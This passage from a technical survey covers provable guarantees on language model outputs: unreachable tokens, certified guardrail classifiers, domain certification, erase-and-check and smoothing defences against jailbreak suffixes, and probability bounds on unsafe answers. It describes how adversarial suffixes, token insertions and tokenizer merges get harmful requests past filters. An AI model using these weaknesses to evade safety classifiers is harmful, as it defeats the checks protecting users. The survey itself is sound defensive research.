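The affected tokens in the 13 Helsinki models were mostly single characters and garbled fragments. Only two were word stems, the English "erecti" and a Russian stem meaning "preliminary", and in both cases the model could spell the word with other tokens. A certificate that rules out a token therefore does not rule out the word it belongs to.

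High dimension probably explains why such tokens are rare. The random model of GPT-2's embeddings used earlier has 50,000 vectors of 768 independent normal coordinates. If $h$ equals a token's own vector in this model, that token's logit is about 768 and the highest of the other 49,999 is about 117, so the token ranks first by a wide margin. The vectors in trained models are less regular, and Grivas and colleagues found that rare tokens were the most likely to fail or to need a long search.

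There is little later evidence. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) reports running the same code on two more language models and finding no such token. No one seems to have published a check of a language model from 2025 or 2026. An outsider could run one, though, because the test depends only on the set of logit vectors that the output matrix can produce. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) explains how a customer can recover this set from a model's outputs without seeing its weights.

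Meyer and colleagues provide indirect data on newer models. They drew 50 million random vectors from a box around typical final vectors and recorded which token ranked first. In Qwen-2.5 1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, a single token ranked first in 81% of draws. In Google's Gemma-3 270M, no token ranked first in more than about 0.01% of draws. In most models, the great majority of tokens ranked first between once in a million and once in a hundred million draws. A token at the low end of that range may not rank first even once in 50 million draws, so a token that never ranked first in this sample may still be able to.

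*Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) argues that the limited dimension of the output layer does not constrain which token ranks first. That can only be true of a well-chosen output matrix, such as one whose token vectors lie on a circle, where each token ranks first when the hidden state points along its vector. Token D above is a counterexample for matrices in general.

For most models, the last layer alone rules out no token and therefore no string. Checking only that layer means assuming that the earlier layers can produce any $h$ at any step, but they may never produce the $h$ that a token needs.

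### Boxes around harmful activations

One can shrink the set of final vectors by looking at those that real texts produce. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, did this for guardrail classifiers, which are separate models that read a conversation and block it if it seems harmful. They trained three, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B (a model with 8 billion weights from Meta). Each computes a score between 0 and 1,

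$$f(h)=\sigma(w\cdot h+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac1{1+e^{-z}},$$

and flags the text if the score exceeds a threshold $\tau$.

They ran 10,000 toxic texts through each classifier and drew a box around the final vectors, after rotating the coordinates so that the box fitted tightly. Because $\sigma$ always increases, the lowest score in a box with limits $l_i$ and $u_i$ is exactly $\sigma(z_{\min})$, where

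$$z_{\min}=\sum_i\min(w_il_i,\;w_iu_i)+b .$$

Suppose $w=(1,-2)$, $b=0.5$, and the box is $[1,2]\times[-1,0]$. The score is lowest at the corner $(1,0)$, where $z=1.5$ and the score is 0.82, so with a threshold of 0.8 the classifier flags every point in the box. If the second coordinate can go up to 0.5, the lowest score drops to 0.62 and the proof fails. The calculation takes one pass over the coordinates and treats the head exactly.

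For all three classifiers, the box contained vectors that the classifier would let through. The same was true when Kezins and colleagues grouped the texts into clusters with a box around each, and when they lowered the threshold until the classifier caught every harmful text in a small test set. The single box was certain to fail because it contained texts that the classifier had misclassified. Some of the 10,000 texts scored as low as 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, far below the thresholds. Some of these misclassifications may be labelling problems, since one of the two printed examples has an offensive prompt followed by a harmless reply.

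Even a successful proof would have left most toxic texts uncovered for Llama, the largest classifier, because its box contained only 23% of the toxic texts not used to build it, compared with 83% for GPT-2. Kezins and colleagues attribute this to the larger model spreading harmful texts over a more dispersed region. The number of dimensions could explain much of the gap. In any given coordinate, a new text has a probability of about $2/9{,}901$ of falling outside the range of 9,900 earlier ones. If the coordinates were independent, the chance of staying inside all of them would be 86% for GPT-2's 768 dimensions and 44% for Llama's 4,096.

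The researchers also fitted a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the final vectors and calculated how much of it each classifier flags. At the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error, BERT flagged 55%, GPT-2 90% and Llama 80%. At the lower threshold BERT flagged 100%, but only 63% of the test texts it flagged were harmful, down from 93%. These figures describe random draws from the fitted distribution, while an attacker chooses prompts deliberately. The fit is also questionable, because the Llama classifier flagged only 80% of the distribution but all 100 harmful texts in its test set.

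When a box fails the test, the vector that fails need not come from any prompt. Ten-token prompts can produce at most $10^{47}$ different final vectors, while 768 numbers in a 16-bit format have about $10^{3{,}699}$ combinations, so nearly every point in such a box belongs to no short prompt. This is the same relaxation gap as at the first layer. One can search for a prompt whose final vector comes close to the given one, so Kezins and colleagues' statement that it is fundamentally impossible to turn such a vector back into text is too strong as a general claim. But the search may fail, and the box calculation does not show whether a suitable prompt exists.

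### Counting prompts against strings

One can prove that most strings are unreachable without looking at the weights. Under greedy decoding, each prompt has one output. With $V=50{,}000$ there are about $10^{47}$ prompts of at most ten tokens, so the model can write at most $10^{47}$ different strings of 20 tokens. There are $V^{20}\approx10^{94}$ such strings, so at most about one in $10^{47}$ is reachable. In general, prompts of at most $k$ tokens reach at most a share of about

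$$V^{\,k-n}$$

of all strings of $n$ tokens. For $k=10$ and $n=11$, this is already only one in 50,000. The argument applies to every deterministic model and every fixed text, including models with no safety training.

A similar count works for sampled decoding. The probabilities of all the 20-token strings that could follow a prompt add up to at most one, so at most 100 of them can have a probability of 1% or more. Ten-token prompts can therefore give that much probability to at most $10^{49}$ strings, or one in $10^{45}$ of all 20-token strings. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version for prompts limited to some fixed fraction of the answer's length. For every answer length above a threshold, there is an answer to which no such prompt gives a probability above a chosen level. The threshold does not depend on the model.

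The limit is close to what models can do with slightly longer prompts. A chatbot asked to repeat a 20-token string will often do so, and the request takes perhaps 25 tokens. Counting can't rule this out, because the prompt already contains the answer.

### The same count for soft prompts

Meyer and colleagues extend the count to soft prompts. A soft prompt of $m$ vectors has $dm$ coordinates, and the count is finite only if the vectors have limited size and the model has limited precision. They assume that the vectors lie in a ball of radius $r$. They call a string accessible if some soft prompt produces it and keeps producing it when the prompt moves by up to $\varepsilon/2$. Each accessible string then has a ball of radius $\varepsilon/2$ to itself, and the balls for different strings do not overlap. All these balls fit in a ball of radius $r+\varepsilon/2$, so comparing volumes gives

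$$\text{number of accessible strings}\;\le\;\left(\frac{r+\varepsilon/2}{\varepsilon/2}\right)^{dm}=\left(1+\frac{2r}{\varepsilon}\right)^{dm}.$$

There are $V^n$ strings of length $n$, so some are inaccessible as soon as

$$n>m\cdot\frac{d\,\ln(1+2r/\varepsilon)}{\ln V} .$$

The threshold grows linearly with the number of soft-prompt vectors. Beyond it, each extra token reduces the upper bound on the share of accessible strings by a factor of $V$.

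To test this, they adjusted one to five vectors by gradient descent for 3,000 steps to make the model produce a target string, then checked whether it wrote the string exactly. The targets were passages from old books and random token strings, with 20 targets for each combination of lengths. The success rate stayed high up to a certain target length and then dropped sharply. In Qwen-2.5 1.5B, the length at which half of the attempts succeeded grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of vectors. The model could reproduce longer book passages than random strings, probably because it can predict part of a natural text on its own.

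The table below compares the theoretical and measured slopes for book passages, in output tokens per soft-prompt vector. The slopes are calculated from the published constants and ratios. The last column gives the ratio after Meyer and colleagues adjusted for the shape of the region that final vectors occupy and for the unequal regions of different tokens.

| Model | Bound | Measured | Ratio | Ratio after refinement |
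|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 836 | 90 | 9.2 | 6.7 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,100 | 112 | 9.8 | 6.0 |
| Pythia-1B | 2,234 | 288 | 7.8 | 4.6 |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 1,003 | 71 | 14.1 | 7.9 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 1,630 | 80 | 20.4 | 10.8 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 1,975 | 138 | 14.3 | 10.7 |
| Gemma-3 270M | 513 | 45 | 11.5 | 8.8 |

The paper's summary puts the gap at less than a factor of 10, but this does not hold for every model in the table, even after refinement. The refined figures are also estimates, because they assume that each token's region takes up the same share of the space whatever came before it. Part of the gap may come from the search, since a failed gradient descent does not prove that a string is inaccessible.

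The unrefined bound also depends on assumptions about its two constants. Meyer and colleagues estimate $r$ as the largest coordinate among the final vectors of randomly sampled prompts. Sampling can miss larger values, and the vectors they optimise enter at the first layer, where the range may differ. Doubling $r$ would raise the bound for Pythia-160M by only about 6%, however. They set $\varepsilon$ to $2^{-10}$, the gap between 1 and the next larger number in a 16-bit format, and use it for numbers of every size, although the gaps in that format widen as numbers grow.

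With these constants, the formula counts about 17 bits per coordinate for Pythia-160M, more than a 16-bit number can hold. If the prompt vectors are stored in 16 bits, counting every bit pattern gives a slope of 787 instead of 836 and requires no radius. Counting bit patterns also gives a smaller slope for every other model in the table except Gemma.

The soft-prompt bound is very weak for text prompts. A real token can take only $V$ values, so each one adds at most one token to the output length beyond which counting rules out some strings. That threshold is ten tokens for ten-token prompts, but about 8,360 for ten soft-prompt vectors in Pythia-160M.

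Meyer and colleagues also prove a limit for prompts of any length, assuming that a model cannot tell apart two prompts whose vectors occur in nearly the same proportions. A model that can find one important sentence in a long document may violate this assumption. Even if it holds, the limit is too high to matter in practice, since with their constants for Pythia-160M it excludes only strings longer than $10^{4{,}159}$ tokens. To illustrate the idea, they trained models to copy random strings of up to 50 tokens and found that accuracy collapsed at some greater length. But a model that fails to copy a string might still write it after a different prompt.

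### Which strings are out of reach

The count shows that almost all long strings are unreachable from short prompts, but it does not certify that any particular string is unreachable. The outputs that worry an operator are also unlike most 20-token strings, which are gibberish. Claude Shannon estimated that English carries roughly one bit of information per letter. With four letters to a token, there are only about $2^{80}\approx10^{24}$ typical English passages of 20 tokens, far fewer than the $10^{47}$ ten-token prompts, so the count does not rule out that every such passage is reachable. Ten tokens carry about 156 bits, so the count starts to exclude typical English at around 39 tokens. At 60 tokens, at most about one typical passage in $10^{25}$ is reachable. A passage that the model memorised in training may well be among the reachable ones, since a few words can be enough to make the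 model produce it.

The count does give a guarantee for a secret chosen at random after training and kept out of the fixed text. The chance that any ten-token prompt produces the secret is at most the number of prompts divided by the number of possible secrets. For a random 256-bit key, this is about $2^{-100}$. For a 128-bit key there is no guarantee, because ten tokens can carry more than 128 bits and a prompt might spell out the key. The bound does not apply to a secret the model has seen.

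Deciding whether any short prompt produces a particular string requires examining the model, and this problem is hard in the worst case, as described earlier. Yu and colleagues prove NP-completeness under greedy decoding, even for a single question and answer.

They also prove a limit that applies to particular strings, for prompts whose length grows more slowly than the answer's, for example with its square root. For any fixed model without layer normalisation, once the answer is long enough, such prompts barely change the average loss per token, where the loss is minus the logarithm of the token's probability. This is because attention averages over everything written so far. In the earlier example, ten prompt tokens could get at most 21% of the attention against 100 other tokens, and at most 0.27% against 10,000.

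Suppose a 10,000-token string has an average loss of 3 per token with no prompt, and short prompts can change this by at most 1. Then no short prompt gives the string a probability above $e^{-20{,}000}$. The length at which the theorem takes effect depends on the model's weights, and Yu and colleagues do not calculate it for any real model. The theorem is also much weaker for greedy decoding, because the highest-ranked of 50,000 tokens may have a probability as low as 1 in 50,000. To prove that greedy decoding never produces the string, the average loss would have to exceed $\ln 50{,}000\approx10.8$ under every prompt.

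## Systems modified so that a bound holds for every prompt

The methods so far try to prove something about an unmodified network. An operator can also build a system around the network and prove something about the whole system, which can be much easier. A crude example is a program that compares every answer with a list of forbidden strings and withholds any match. No prompt of any length can make that system output a listed string, and the proof doesn't depend on the network. But the list has to contain every spelling and paraphrase that the operator wants to block.

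More flexible systems replace the list with a second model. As described earlier, choosing a defence is hard in the worst case if the system must still give the required answers to a set of harmless prompts. The methods below avoid that problem by accepting the loss of some useful answers.

### Testing each answer with a small model of the permitted topic

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, consider chatbots with a narrow job, such as answering health questions. Their system, VALID, combines a capable language model $L$ with a small guide model $G$, which they train from scratch on text from the permitted domain. For a prompt $x$, $L$ draws an answer $y$ of $N$ tokens at random. The system then compares $L(y|x)$, the probability that $L$ writes $y$ after $x$, with $G(y)$, the probability that $G$ writes $y$ without any prompt. It releases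 $y$ only if

$$\log_2\frac{L(y|x)}{G(y)}\le kN ,$$

where the operator chooses $k$. Otherwise it discards $y$ and $L$ draws again. After $T$ failed draws the system declines to answer.

Let $M(y|x)$ be the probability that the whole system returns $y$. To return $y$ on a given draw, the system must have rejected all earlier draws, which has probability at most 1, and $L$ must then draw $y$, which has probability $L(y|x)$. If $y$ fails the test, the system never returns it. If $y$ passes, then $L(y|x)\le 2^{kN}G(y)$, because that is what the test checks. Adding up the $T$ draws gives

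$$M(y|x)\le T\cdot 2^{kN}\cdot G(y) .$$

The right-hand side does not contain $x$, so the bound holds for every prompt of every length. Computing it for a given answer takes one run of the small model.

Emde and colleagues illustrate the test with made-up token probabilities, which also serve to work through the bound. Suppose $L$ gives each token of an answer a probability of 0.1. $G$ gives each token 0.05 if the answer is on topic and 0.01 if it is not. The logarithm of the ratio is then 1 per token for the on-topic answer and 3.3 for the off-topic one, so a threshold of $k=2$ separates them. For an off-topic answer of ten tokens and $T=1$, the bound is

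$$2^{20}\times 0.01^{10}\approx 10^{-14}.$$

An attacker may find a prompt that makes $L$ certain to write this answer. The logarithm of the ratio is then 66, above the limit of 20, so the system rejects the answer. The answer passes only if its probability under $L$ is at most $10^{-14}$, and $L$ almost never writes an answer that unlikely.

The bound also limits good answers. For the on-topic answer it is $2^{20}\times0.05^{10}\approx10^{-7}$, so the system almost never gives that answer, even when it is clearly the right one. If $L$ gives each token a probability of 0.5, the answer fails the test. With $k=5$ the on-topic answer passes whatever probability $L$ gives it, but the bound for the off-topic answer rises to about $10^{-5}$.

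With greedy decoding, the system becomes a verifier of the kind discussed at the start. $L$ writes its one answer with probability 1, so the test releases $y$ only if $G(y)\ge2^{-kN}$, and no prompt can produce a string below that limit. With $k=5$ the limit for ten tokens is about $10^{-15}$, so the on-topic answer ($10^{-13}$) can pass and the off-topic one ($10^{-20}$) never does. The test has to use the probability with which the system draws the answer. If an operator decodes greedily but puts the softmax probabilities into the test, the off-topic answer passes with a log ratio of 3.3 per token, below $k=5$, and the system returns it every time.

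### What the bound on single answers leaves out

The bound applies to each off-topic answer separately, so 100,000 answers with a limit of $10^{-5}$ each could together have probability 1. Emde and colleagues note that they cannot compute the sum, because there are too many off-topic strings and nobody can describe the set precisely. They instead certify a system at level $\epsilon$ if the bound is at most $\epsilon$ for every answer in a finite test set.

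They suggest that an operator who handles ten requests a second and tolerates outputting one answer from the test set per year should choose $\epsilon\approx10^{-9}$. The operator handles about $3\times10^8$ requests a year, so this is right if the test set contains a single answer. If it contains 1,000, the bounds would allow about 300 of them to be output a year.

In the experiments, the permitted domains were Shakespeare's plays, computer science news and medical questions. For the medical system, $L$ was Llama-3-8B and $G$ had 184 million weights. Emde and colleagues trained $G$ first on about 200,000 question-answer pairs from PubMedQA, a dataset built from medical research papers, and then on answers that $L$ gave to such questions. The off-topic answers came from a general question-answering dataset.

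When $k$ was set so that each system wrongly rejected 10% of on-topic texts, 95% of off-topic texts in each of the three domains had a bound below $10^{-10}$. For medical questions, a threshold of $k=5.35$ separated the two groups best, rejecting 99% of off-topic answers and 1% of on-topic ones.

Certifying every answer in the off-topic set reduces performance more, because the answer with the highest bound determines $\epsilon$. The researchers measured this loss on PubMedQA's test questions, whose answers are yes, no or maybe. They counted a question as correct only if $L$ chose the right option and the reference answer, written out in full, passed the test.

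| Level certified for the off-topic test set | PubMedQA score |
|---|---|
| None | 73.4% |
| $\epsilon=10^{-5}$ | 66.7% |
| $\epsilon=10^{-10}$ | 47.7% |

The bound is weak for short answers. In the made-up example with $k=5$, an off-topic answer of two tokens has a bound of $2^{10}\times0.01^2\approx0.1$, so an attacker could get it up to about one time in ten.

$G$ also doesn't take the prompt as input. In an example from Emde and colleagues, a tax chatbot for which "Once a year" is a normal answer would release the same answer when asked how often one should shower. A small $G$ may not distinguish a correct medical statement from its opposite, so the bound keeps the system on topic but doesn't make its advice safe. An attacker can also prompt $L$ to begin its answer with a string that raises the probability $G$ assigns to what follows. The bound still holds for the resulting answer, but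 it may be much looser.

### Checking shortened versions of the prompt

Other systems use a classifier to block harmful requests before the language model reads them. An attacker can try to get a harmful request past the classifier by adding meaningless tokens to it. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, trained such a filter from DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, and attacked it with an automated search. When the search added 20 tokens to the end of each harmful test prompt, the filter labelled every prompt as safe.

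Their defence, erase-and-check, runs the filter on the prompt and also on the versions with the last token removed, the last two tokens removed, and so on up to $d$ tokens. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any version. The guarantee takes two lines to prove:

- Suppose the filter flags a request $P$, and an attacker appends a suffix $\alpha$ of at most $d$ tokens.
- Removing the last $|\alpha|$ tokens of $P+\alpha$ gives back $P$, which the filter flags, so the system blocks $P+\alpha$.

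For suffixes of up to 20 tokens, the system calls the filter 21 times per prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{94}$ such suffixes, and one run of the filter on $P$ alone certifies that the system blocks $P$ followed by any of them. Here $P$ is the fixed text from earlier, and the suffix is the free prompt that follows it. The certificate covers only the decision to block, so it holds however the language model would have responded.

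The number of calls grows quickly if the attacker can add tokens elsewhere, because the system must then try removing every possible block of up to 20 neighbouring tokens, or every possible set of up to 20 tokens. The average harmful request in the experiments had 16 tokens, so adding 20 makes a prompt of 36.

| Where the attacker may add 20 tokens | Versions to check for a 36-token prompt |
|---|---|
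| At the end | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 531 |
| Anywhere, separately | 55 billion |

In the last case, Kumar and colleagues went up to six tokens with the DistilBERT filter, which took 28 seconds per prompt.

### Dependence on the filter's accuracy

Because the filter's verdict on $P$ carries over to every attacked version, the certified detection rate equals the share of unaltered harmful prompts that the filter flags. Kumar and colleagues took their prompts from AdvBench, a public list of 520 harmful requests. The language model Llama 2, instructed to act as the filter, flagged 92% of the 520. The DistilBERT filter flagged all 120 that were kept out of its training. With no misses in 120 prompts, its true miss rate could still be as high as 2.5% at 95% confidence.

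These rates hold for every $d$, but there is no guarantee for the 8% of requests that Llama 2 missed, or for requests reworded so that the filter doesn't recognise them. A guarantee for up to 20 added tokens also doesn't cover an attacker who adds 21.

The proof also assumes that appending a suffix leaves the request's tokens unchanged. When the input is text, the tokenizer may merge the last letters of the request with the first letters of the suffix. If the request ends in "bomb" and the suffix starts with "s", "bombs" may become one token, and removing it also removes "bomb". Removing characters instead of tokens would avoid this problem but require more calls.

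Checking more versions of a prompt makes the system more likely to block a harmless one. If the filter wrongly flagged 0.2% of harmless versions independently, the system would block 4% of harmless prompts with 21 versions and 65% with 531. The errors are not independent, however, and Kumar and colleagues reduced them by including shortened harmless prompts in DistilBERT's training. The system passed 97% of harmless prompts using Llama 2 and 98% using DistilBERT when it checked versions with up to 20 tokens removed from the end. The DistilBERT system still passed 98.3% when it checked versions with a block of up to 30 tokens removed from anywhere.

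ChatGPT wrote those harmless prompts, and they were easy ones, such as a request to describe the life of Marie Curie. Some harmless prompts will always cause a false alarm, because the proof applies to them too. If the filter flags "How do I make a bomb", the system must also block "How do I make a bomb calorimeter", which asks about a standard laboratory instrument. The published rates don't show how often such cases occur in real use.

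### Averaging over random changes to the prompt

Randomised smoothing averages a classifier's predictions over many randomly altered copies of an input to certify classifiers that are too large to analyse directly. SAFER uses it to certify BERT against synonym substitutions. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) applies it to detectors of harmful prompts.

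In one version, each token of the prompt $x$ is replaced by a mask symbol with probability $\beta$. Let $g(x)$ be the probability that the detector flags the resulting copy. Now let an attacker change $d$ tokens of $x$ to get $x'$. With probability $\beta^d$ the masks cover all $d$ changed positions, and then nothing distinguishes the copies of $x$ from those of $x'$. Copies in which some changed token remains visible can account for at most $1-\beta^d$ of $g(x)$, so

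$$g(x')\ \ge\ g(x)-(1-\beta^d) .$$

The system blocks a prompt $x$ if $g(x)\ge\tau$, where $\tau$ is a threshold. A harmful prompt is therefore certified against $d$ changes if $g(x)\ge1-\beta^d+\tau$. Chen and colleagues use $\tau=4.6\times10^{-5}$, and $\beta=0.1$ when the attacker may change any token of the prompt.

| Tokens changed | Share of copies of the original that the detector must flag |
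|---|---|
| 1 | 90.005% |
| 2 | 99.005% |
| 3 | 99.905% |
| 4 | 99.995% |
| 5 | more than 100%, so impossible |

At this threshold, the system blocks a prompt if the detector flags as few as one in 22,000 copies. To be 99% confident that a prompt is below the threshold, an operator would need to test about 100,000 copies and have none flagged. Raising the threshold to 0.1 reduces the average number of certified changes to zero. Chen and colleagues chose the low threshold using harmless prompts but do not give an independent estimate of the false alarm rate.

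A second version replaces tokens with random other tokens instead of a mask symbol. Chen and colleagues estimated $g$ from a million copies of each of 50 AdvBench prompts. Their detectors were language models instructed to recognise harmful requests, including GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model that they could only query. The table gives the average number of tokens that can be changed in a harmful prompt while it provably stays blocked.

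| Detector | Masked tokens | Random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.92 | 1.86 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.82 | 1.54 |
| GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.02 |

A much larger number would make little sense for prompts this short. If a request needs both a harmful action and a target, changing two tokens can make it harmless. Chen and colleagues estimate from their own annotation that prompts keep their meaning through at most 2.12 arbitrary changes on average.

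The method cannot certify any prompt against more changes than the largest $d$ with $\beta^d\ge\tau$, which is 7 for $\beta=0.25$. This cap becomes the limit for longer prompts. When the researchers repeated each request five times, they estimated that the meaning would survive 14.6 changes, but the certificates with masks covered 6.84 on average. Raising $\beta$ raises the cap but hides more of the request from the detector.

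### How the certificates compare with attacks

Chen and colleagues also attacked four defences that involve no randomness: a filter that blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability, and three methods that add protective text to the prompt. Their search could append 20 tokens and had full access to the model and the defence. Across three models, 11 of the 12 model-defence combinations refused none of the 50 harmful requests, and the twelfth refused 2%. Refusal rates had been between 24% and 100% when the attacker prepared the suffix without access to the defence. The evaluation only checked for standard refusal phrases, so these rates are rough measures of harm.

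Under the same attack with full access, defences that randomly alter the prompt still refused 62% to 88% of the requests, but this does not show that they are safe. Chen and colleagues argue that the randomness obstructs the attack's search, so it misses suffixes that would work. They point out that a suffix asking the model to refuse and explain the danger turns a harmful request into a harmless one, which a good detector should let through.

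The certificates do not establish the refusal rate for a 20-token suffix either, because they cover far fewer than 20 changes. In tests where the first ten tokens of the request stayed fixed and the rest could change, the Llama-3-8B detector with masks was certified for an average of 6.57 changes at $\beta=0.25$. At this setting, the guaranteed refusal rate for a 20-token suffix is zero and the measured rate is an upper limit, so the true rate could be anywhere in between.

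The smoothing certificates cover only token replacements, not insertions or deletions. They apply to the detector's verdict, not to what the language model would write. Each also has a 1% chance of being wrong because it rests on a sample of copies. In an experiment on 50 prompts, this allows an average of 0.5 wrong certificates.

Erase-and-check avoids some of these limits because it blocks a prompt if even one version is flagged, whereas ordinary smoothing takes a majority vote. Kumar and colleagues prove that a majority vote over versions with up to $d$ tokens removed cannot certify suffixes longer than $d/2$, or 10 tokens for $d=20$. Chen's very low threshold brings smoothing closer to erase-and-check, since a few flagged copies are enough to block a prompt.

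### Later smoothing methods

SmoothLLM, an earlier defence that alters random characters, also came with a certificate, but it assumed that an attack always fails once a fixed number of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds, because the success rate of real attacks falls exponentially as more characters change instead of dropping to zero. It replaces the assumption with a probability fitted to known attacks. The resulting bound is more realistic, but it would not cover an attack that tolerates more changes than those in the data. *CluCERT* (2025) reduces the computation needed for smoothing by replacing words with synonyms from a dictionary and from similar embeddings, a step that requires no calls to a language model.

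Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, keep the structural part of the prompt fixed and show the model only a random selection of the remaining tokens. If a text has 100 such tokens, the model sees 10 and the attacker has changed 5, the selection misses all the changes with probability

$$\binom{95}{10}\Big/\binom{100}{10}\approx 0.58 .$$

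Cheng and colleagues train the model to work with incomplete prompts because it sees so little of the text. On Llama-3, gradient-based attacks succeeded 1.2% of the time instead of 84.2%. The system kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless prompts, compared with 74.3% for methods that alter characters. The drop in attack success was measured in experiments, and the proof covers only a limited number of changed tokens. Cheng and colleagues call the certificate deterministic. But there are $1.7\times10^{13}$ ways to select 10 tokens from 100, so a practical system would have to sample them, and its guarantee would hold only with some level of confidence.

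*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) gives a theoretical analysis that applies to smoothing defences in general. The method it proposes needs only query access, so it also works for closed models.

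## Bounds for one prompt or for random prompts, and what prompt search shows

The guarantees in the last section hold for systems that block or discard some of the model's answers. A verifier can still get sound bounds on an unmodified model for a fixed prompt. With greedy decoding a single run is enough, but a model that samples can give an enormous number of answers to the same prompt, so the verifier has to bound the total probability of the bad ones.

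### Growing a tree of answers

*BEAVER* builds a tree of partial answers. Each run of the model on the prompt and a partial answer gives the probability of every possible next token. Multiplying these probabilities along a branch gives $\mu(s)$, the probability that the model begins its answer with $s$. A checker decides whether each finished answer satisfies the property. If $C$ is the set of finished answers that satisfy it and $U$ the set of branches not yet settled, the probability $P$ of a satisfying answer obeys

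$$\sum_{s\in C}\mu(s)\ \le\ P\ \le\ \sum_{s\in C}\mu(s)+\sum_{s\in U}\mu(s) .$$

The lower limit assumes that every unsettled branch ends badly, and the upper limit assumes that every one ends well.

BEAVER illustrates this with a toy model that answers a request to list files with a shell command. An answer violates the property if it contains `rm` (delete), `chmod` (change permissions) or the path of the password file. The first run gives `ls` a probability of 0.60, `echo` 0.15, `rm` 0.12, `chmod` 0.05, `cat` 0.05 and an empty answer 0.03. The verifier can discard the `rm` and `chmod` branches because every answer in them is a violation, so $P$ is at most 0.83. The empty answer is safe, so $P$ is at least 0.03.

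The second run extends `ls`. The model stops there with probability 0.18 and otherwise adds `-la` (0.36) or `-R` (0.06). The finished answer `ls` is safe, which raises the lower limit to 0.21. The table continues the example with the toy probabilities, and each run extends the most probable unsettled branch.

| Run | Branch extended | New safe answers | Limits on $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | start | 0.03 | 0.03 to 0.83 |
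| 2 | `ls` | 0.18 | 0.21 to 0.83 |
| 3 | `ls -la` | 0.30 | 0.51 to 0.83 |
| 4 | `echo` | 0.05 | 0.56 to 0.83 |
| 5 | `echo ~` | 0.10 | 0.66 to 0.83 |

The remaining gap of 0.17 is the total probability of three branches that the verifier has not extended. The limits are valid after every run, so the verifier can stop at any time.

BEAVER stops when every unsettled branch has a probability of at most $\epsilon$, or when it has used up its budget of runs. Extending the most probable branch first provably meets the first condition in the fewest runs possible for any verifier that extends one branch per run. Partial answers of the same length exclude one another, so fewer than $1/\epsilon$ of them can have a probability above $\epsilon$. For answers of up to 32 tokens and $\epsilon=0.001$, this means fewer than 32,000 runs. The experiments had a budget of 2,500 runs per prompt and used an average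 of 538 for one task and 1,139 for another.

### How wide the gaps are

The experiments tested five models with 4 to 70 billion weights on three tasks. The models had to avoid revealing email addresses from the published Enron emails, writing insecure C or C++ code, and writing toxic text. Each task had 300 prompts, all with instructions that pushed the model to misbehave. The table gives the average gap between the two limits on $P$ for two of the tasks. The last column shows the gaps for a simpler verifier that draws random answers and uses the exact probability of each distinct one. Its limits are also sound, but it stops as soon as it can classify a prompt, which widens some of its gaps.

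| Model | Email addresses | Toxic text | Toxic text, random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.004 | 0.224 | 0.343 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.009 | 0.286 | 0.934 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.043 | 0.390 | 0.975 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.020 | 0.220 | 0.444 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.013 | 0.215 | 0.961 |

The email answers had at most 16 tokens, and the model usually put most of its probability on a few addresses. Toxic text can take many forms, each with a small probability, and these together account for the gap.

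More computation narrows such gaps slowly. For insecure code and Qwen3-4B, lowering $\epsilon$ from 0.01 to 0.001 and then to 0.0001 reduced the average gap from 0.393 to 0.247 and then 0.153, while the average number of runs rose from 219 to 1,161 and then 6,126. If this trend continued, a gap of 0.01 would take about 100 million runs per prompt.

BEAVER is therefore much more informative about common failures than rare ones. It counts a prompt as safe if answers that satisfy the constraint provably have at least 90% of the probability, so a safe prompt could still produce a violation up to one time in ten. Of the 300 toxicity prompts, 142 were safe for Qwen3-4B and one was safe for Llama-3.3-70B. The bounds also cover only the first 16 or 32 tokens of each answer.

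A model that reasons at length before answering has too many possible chains of reasoning to list, so the developers sampled chains at random and bounded the probability of the answer after each one. In 164 of the chains that Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking wrote for the code task, the drafted code passed the checker. After 80 of these, the final answer provably had a more than 10% chance of being insecure. In the cases the developers inspected, the draft had stopped just before the insecure line.

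Rounding matters here too. The developers report that their software returned different probabilities between runs, so the limits hold for the probabilities it computed.

### Truncated trees and one-sided limits

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) presents an earlier tool, LLMCHECKER, which fixes the size of the tree in advance. At each step, it keeps next tokens in order of probability until their total probability reaches a threshold $\alpha$ or there are $k$ of them. All other tokens lead to a single end state. A probabilistic model checker then computes the probability that the text ever has some property, such as mentioning men more than women.

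The result is exact for the truncated process but not for the model. Most of the gender tests used $\alpha=0.8$, $k=15$ and five output tokens. Even if the kept tokens hold 80% of the probability at each step, five steps may retain only $0.8^5\approx33\%$, and any of the outputs in the other 67% may have the property. So the probability of 0.0000 reported for Gemma-7B does not show that the output is impossible or even rare for the model. BEAVER avoids this by adding the probability it prunes to its upper bound.

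A fixed tree also uses runs on improbable branches. For Mistral-7B and five tokens, the tree had about 260,000 states and took more than 13 hours to build and check. The method works better when a model strongly favours a few continuations. Given the opening words of *Lolita*, Gemma-7B had a 33% chance of closely matching the original in the next five tokens, compared with 6% for Gemma-2B.

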